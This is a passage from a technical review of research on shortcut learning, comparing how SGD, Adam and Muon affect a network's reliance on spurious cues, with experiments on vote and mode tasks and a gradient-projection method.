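Their explanation is that SGD learns the dominant feature first. A handwritten digit covers well over a hundred pixels, so a single faint pixel is a weak component, and SGD's preference for strong components protects the network from relying on it. Once the pixel is bright enough to dominate, the same preference favours the shortcut. Simplicity bias in this sense is a bias towards the strongest feature in the data, which need not be the shortcut, and it resembles the availability that comes with a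 feature's size. For a network pretrained on photographs of animals, the bird may well be the dominant feature of a Waterbirds image, in which case an optimiser that treats all components equally could make shortcut learning worse.

The linear theory explains the early part of these curves better than the end. In the theory both optimisers reach the same function, but here the networks they trained ended up favouring different features. The theory also assumes components that do not overlap, while the pixel and the digit always occurred together. Once a network has learned one of them, the gradients for learning the other shrink, so a difference in order could well become permanent. When the researchers trained linear classifiers on the last hidden layer, they could read out both features from both networks. The networks had therefore learned the same features but gave them different weights.

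Results on two further tasks suggest that learning everything at once has a disadvantage. In one, a linear network translated the same four numbers from seven input formats into seven output formats, but was trained on only 14 of the 49 pairings. With SGD, the network learned a common representation and handled the other pairings too. With spectral gradient descent, it fit the 14 pairings but generalised poorly to the rest.

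In the other task, a small transformer learned to count around a cycle of eight numbers in steps of various sizes. When trained with SGD, but not with Muon, it could also count backwards in twos, which it had never seen in training. This result is fragile, because SGD also failed when the researchers switched to cross-entropy or added standard components such as layer normalisation.

### When an optimiser's advantage disappears

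In *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory*, Zhang and Liu (2026) asked whether such advantages persist when something else about training changes. They trained networks with one hidden layer of 256 ReLU units on 8,192 artificial examples, each with 3,124 inputs, most of them noise unrelated to the label.

In their vote task, the label is the majority of 17 hidden signs. The network receives a separate noisy block of inputs for each sign, along with a stronger cue that matches the label about 90% of the time in training and half the time in testing. Adding up the 17 signs gives the label, so the core feature is linear, although the noise means it can't be recovered perfectly. This task comes closer than the other optimiser comparisons here to the case that Puli and colleagues studied.

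In their mode task, the label is the product of two hidden signs, as in XOR. Three such pairs of signs determine the label for 60%, 30% and 10% of the examples, respectively. The cue matches the label in only about 65% of training examples.

| Test accuracy | SGD | Adam | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote task, examples where the cue is wrong | 35.7% | 38.3% | 24.7% |
| Mode task, examples where the cue is wrong | 81.7% | 72.3% | 83.4% |
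| Mode task, rarest pair | 55.6% | 56.0% | 67.6% |
| Mode task, rarest pair, background weights frozen | 84.9% | 88.6% | 84.4% |

Networks trained with Muon relied on the cue the most in the first task and the least in the second, so an optimiser's effect on shortcut reliance depends on the task. When the researchers removed the cue from training, the networks trained with each of the three optimisers reached about 80% on the vote task, so all of them could have learned the votes much better than they did with the cue present.

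The last two rows concern Muon's advantage on rare patterns, which in ordinary training was 12 points over SGD on the rarest pair. Zhang and Liu then froze the first-layer weights on the background inputs at their random starting values, so the network still received the noise but could no longer adapt to it. All three optimisers improved greatly, and Muon's lead disappeared.

A related experiment used a task with more irrelevant inputs and no shortcut. On the hardest half of the examples, all twenty optimiser configurations tested scored about 50%, the same as guessing. Freezing the weights on the irrelevant inputs raised SGD, Adam and Muon to between 68% and 71%. Blanking out those inputs after ordinary training did not help.

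This fits the finding by Puli and colleagues, and by Bayat and colleagues, that noise lets a model memorise examples instead of learning the core feature. If memorisation explains the result, whether a model can memorise can matter more than the choice of optimiser. But Zhang and Liu do not show that memorisation is the cause, and in the task without a shortcut the freezing also cut trainable weights from about 800,000 to 21,000, which may help by itself.

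### Blocking the directions already learned

Optimisers like Muon strengthen weak patterns indirectly. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, went further and removed the strong patterns from training. The test used the original stacked images, in which the digit is as reliable as the photograph.

The method trains a four-layer network in successive rounds. After each round, Yunis decomposes every weight matrix and stores its top three input directions. The next round starts from new weights and changes each gradient G to

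G(I − VVᵀ)

where the columns of V are all the directions stored so far and I is the identity matrix. Multiplying by this factor deletes the part of the gradient that lies along those directions.

In the first rounds, swapping the digit for the other class's digit made nearly every prediction wrong, while swapping the photograph changed nothing. In later rounds, swapping the photograph produced error rates above 70%. The first layer's strongest directions also changed from recognisable digit shapes to ever finer curves, and finally to patterns in the photograph. Training with Muon alone did not make the network use the photograph. Muon treats the patterns in a gradient equally, but this probably cannot help much with a feature that hardly appears in the gradient, as Shah and colleagues' theorem about slabs suggests.

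This is good evidence that the strongest directions had been preventing the model from using the photograph. The method is less promising as a remedy. Error on ordinary validation images rose over successive rounds because the photographs are harder to classify. The method also deletes whatever is dominant and cannot tell a shortcut from a core feature, so on the faint-pixel images it would presumably delete the digit first.

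The effect disappeared at larger scale. Yunis trained groups of networks on small ImageNet pictures and tested each group's combined features on CIFAR-100, a 100-class photo dataset. Groups trained with the method scored 30.4%, against 29.8% for groups that differed only in their random starting weights. Yunis suspects that a large network can store the same feature again in a new direction.

### What else changes with the optimiser

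Replacing SGD with Adam or Muon changes the order in which a network learns, and it can also keep the network changing when SGD would have almost stopped. Gradients shrink once the examples have large margins, but Adam and Muon rescale their updates, which offsets much of the shrinkage.

Adam also approaches a different final classifier than gradient descent does, even in a linear model. In the four-point task without minority examples, gradient descent approaches the max-margin classifier, which takes B²/(1 + B²) of its output from the shortcut, where B is the shortcut's size relative to the core feature. Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues cite a 2024 proof that Adam approaches the classifier whose largest weight is as small as possible. That classifier gives both features the same weight, so the shortcut supplies B/(1 + B) of the output.

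| Size of the shortcut, relative to the core feature | Shortcut's share, gradient descent | Shortcut's share, Adam |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 9% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 99% | 91% |

Adam relies more on a faint shortcut and less on a bright one, the same crossover as in the pixel experiment. But both features here are linear, and the figures describe the model after unlimited training, so neither a preference for linear functions nor the order of learning can explain the crossover. Some of Adam's behaviour in networks may have the same cause as the crossover here. Muon's crossover needs another explanation, because this model has a single output, so its gradient has only one pattern and Muon moves in the same direction as gradient descent.

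Differences in tuning could also easily explain a gap of a few points between two optimisers. Each optimiser needs its own learning rate, and in Zhang and Liu's larger comparison, 41 of 68 combinations of optimiser and task did best at the edge of the range searched, so better settings may lie outside it. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) found that default training with a careful search over settings often rivals specialised methods for reducing bias.

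Most of the networks are also tiny, and in most of the tasks the core feature is nonlinear or the data contain no counterexamples to the shortcut. In the linear calculation above, adding one minority example of each class would remove the shortcut's share for both Adam and gradient descent. None of these comparisons tests Adam or Muon on Puli and colleagues' noisier version of that task.
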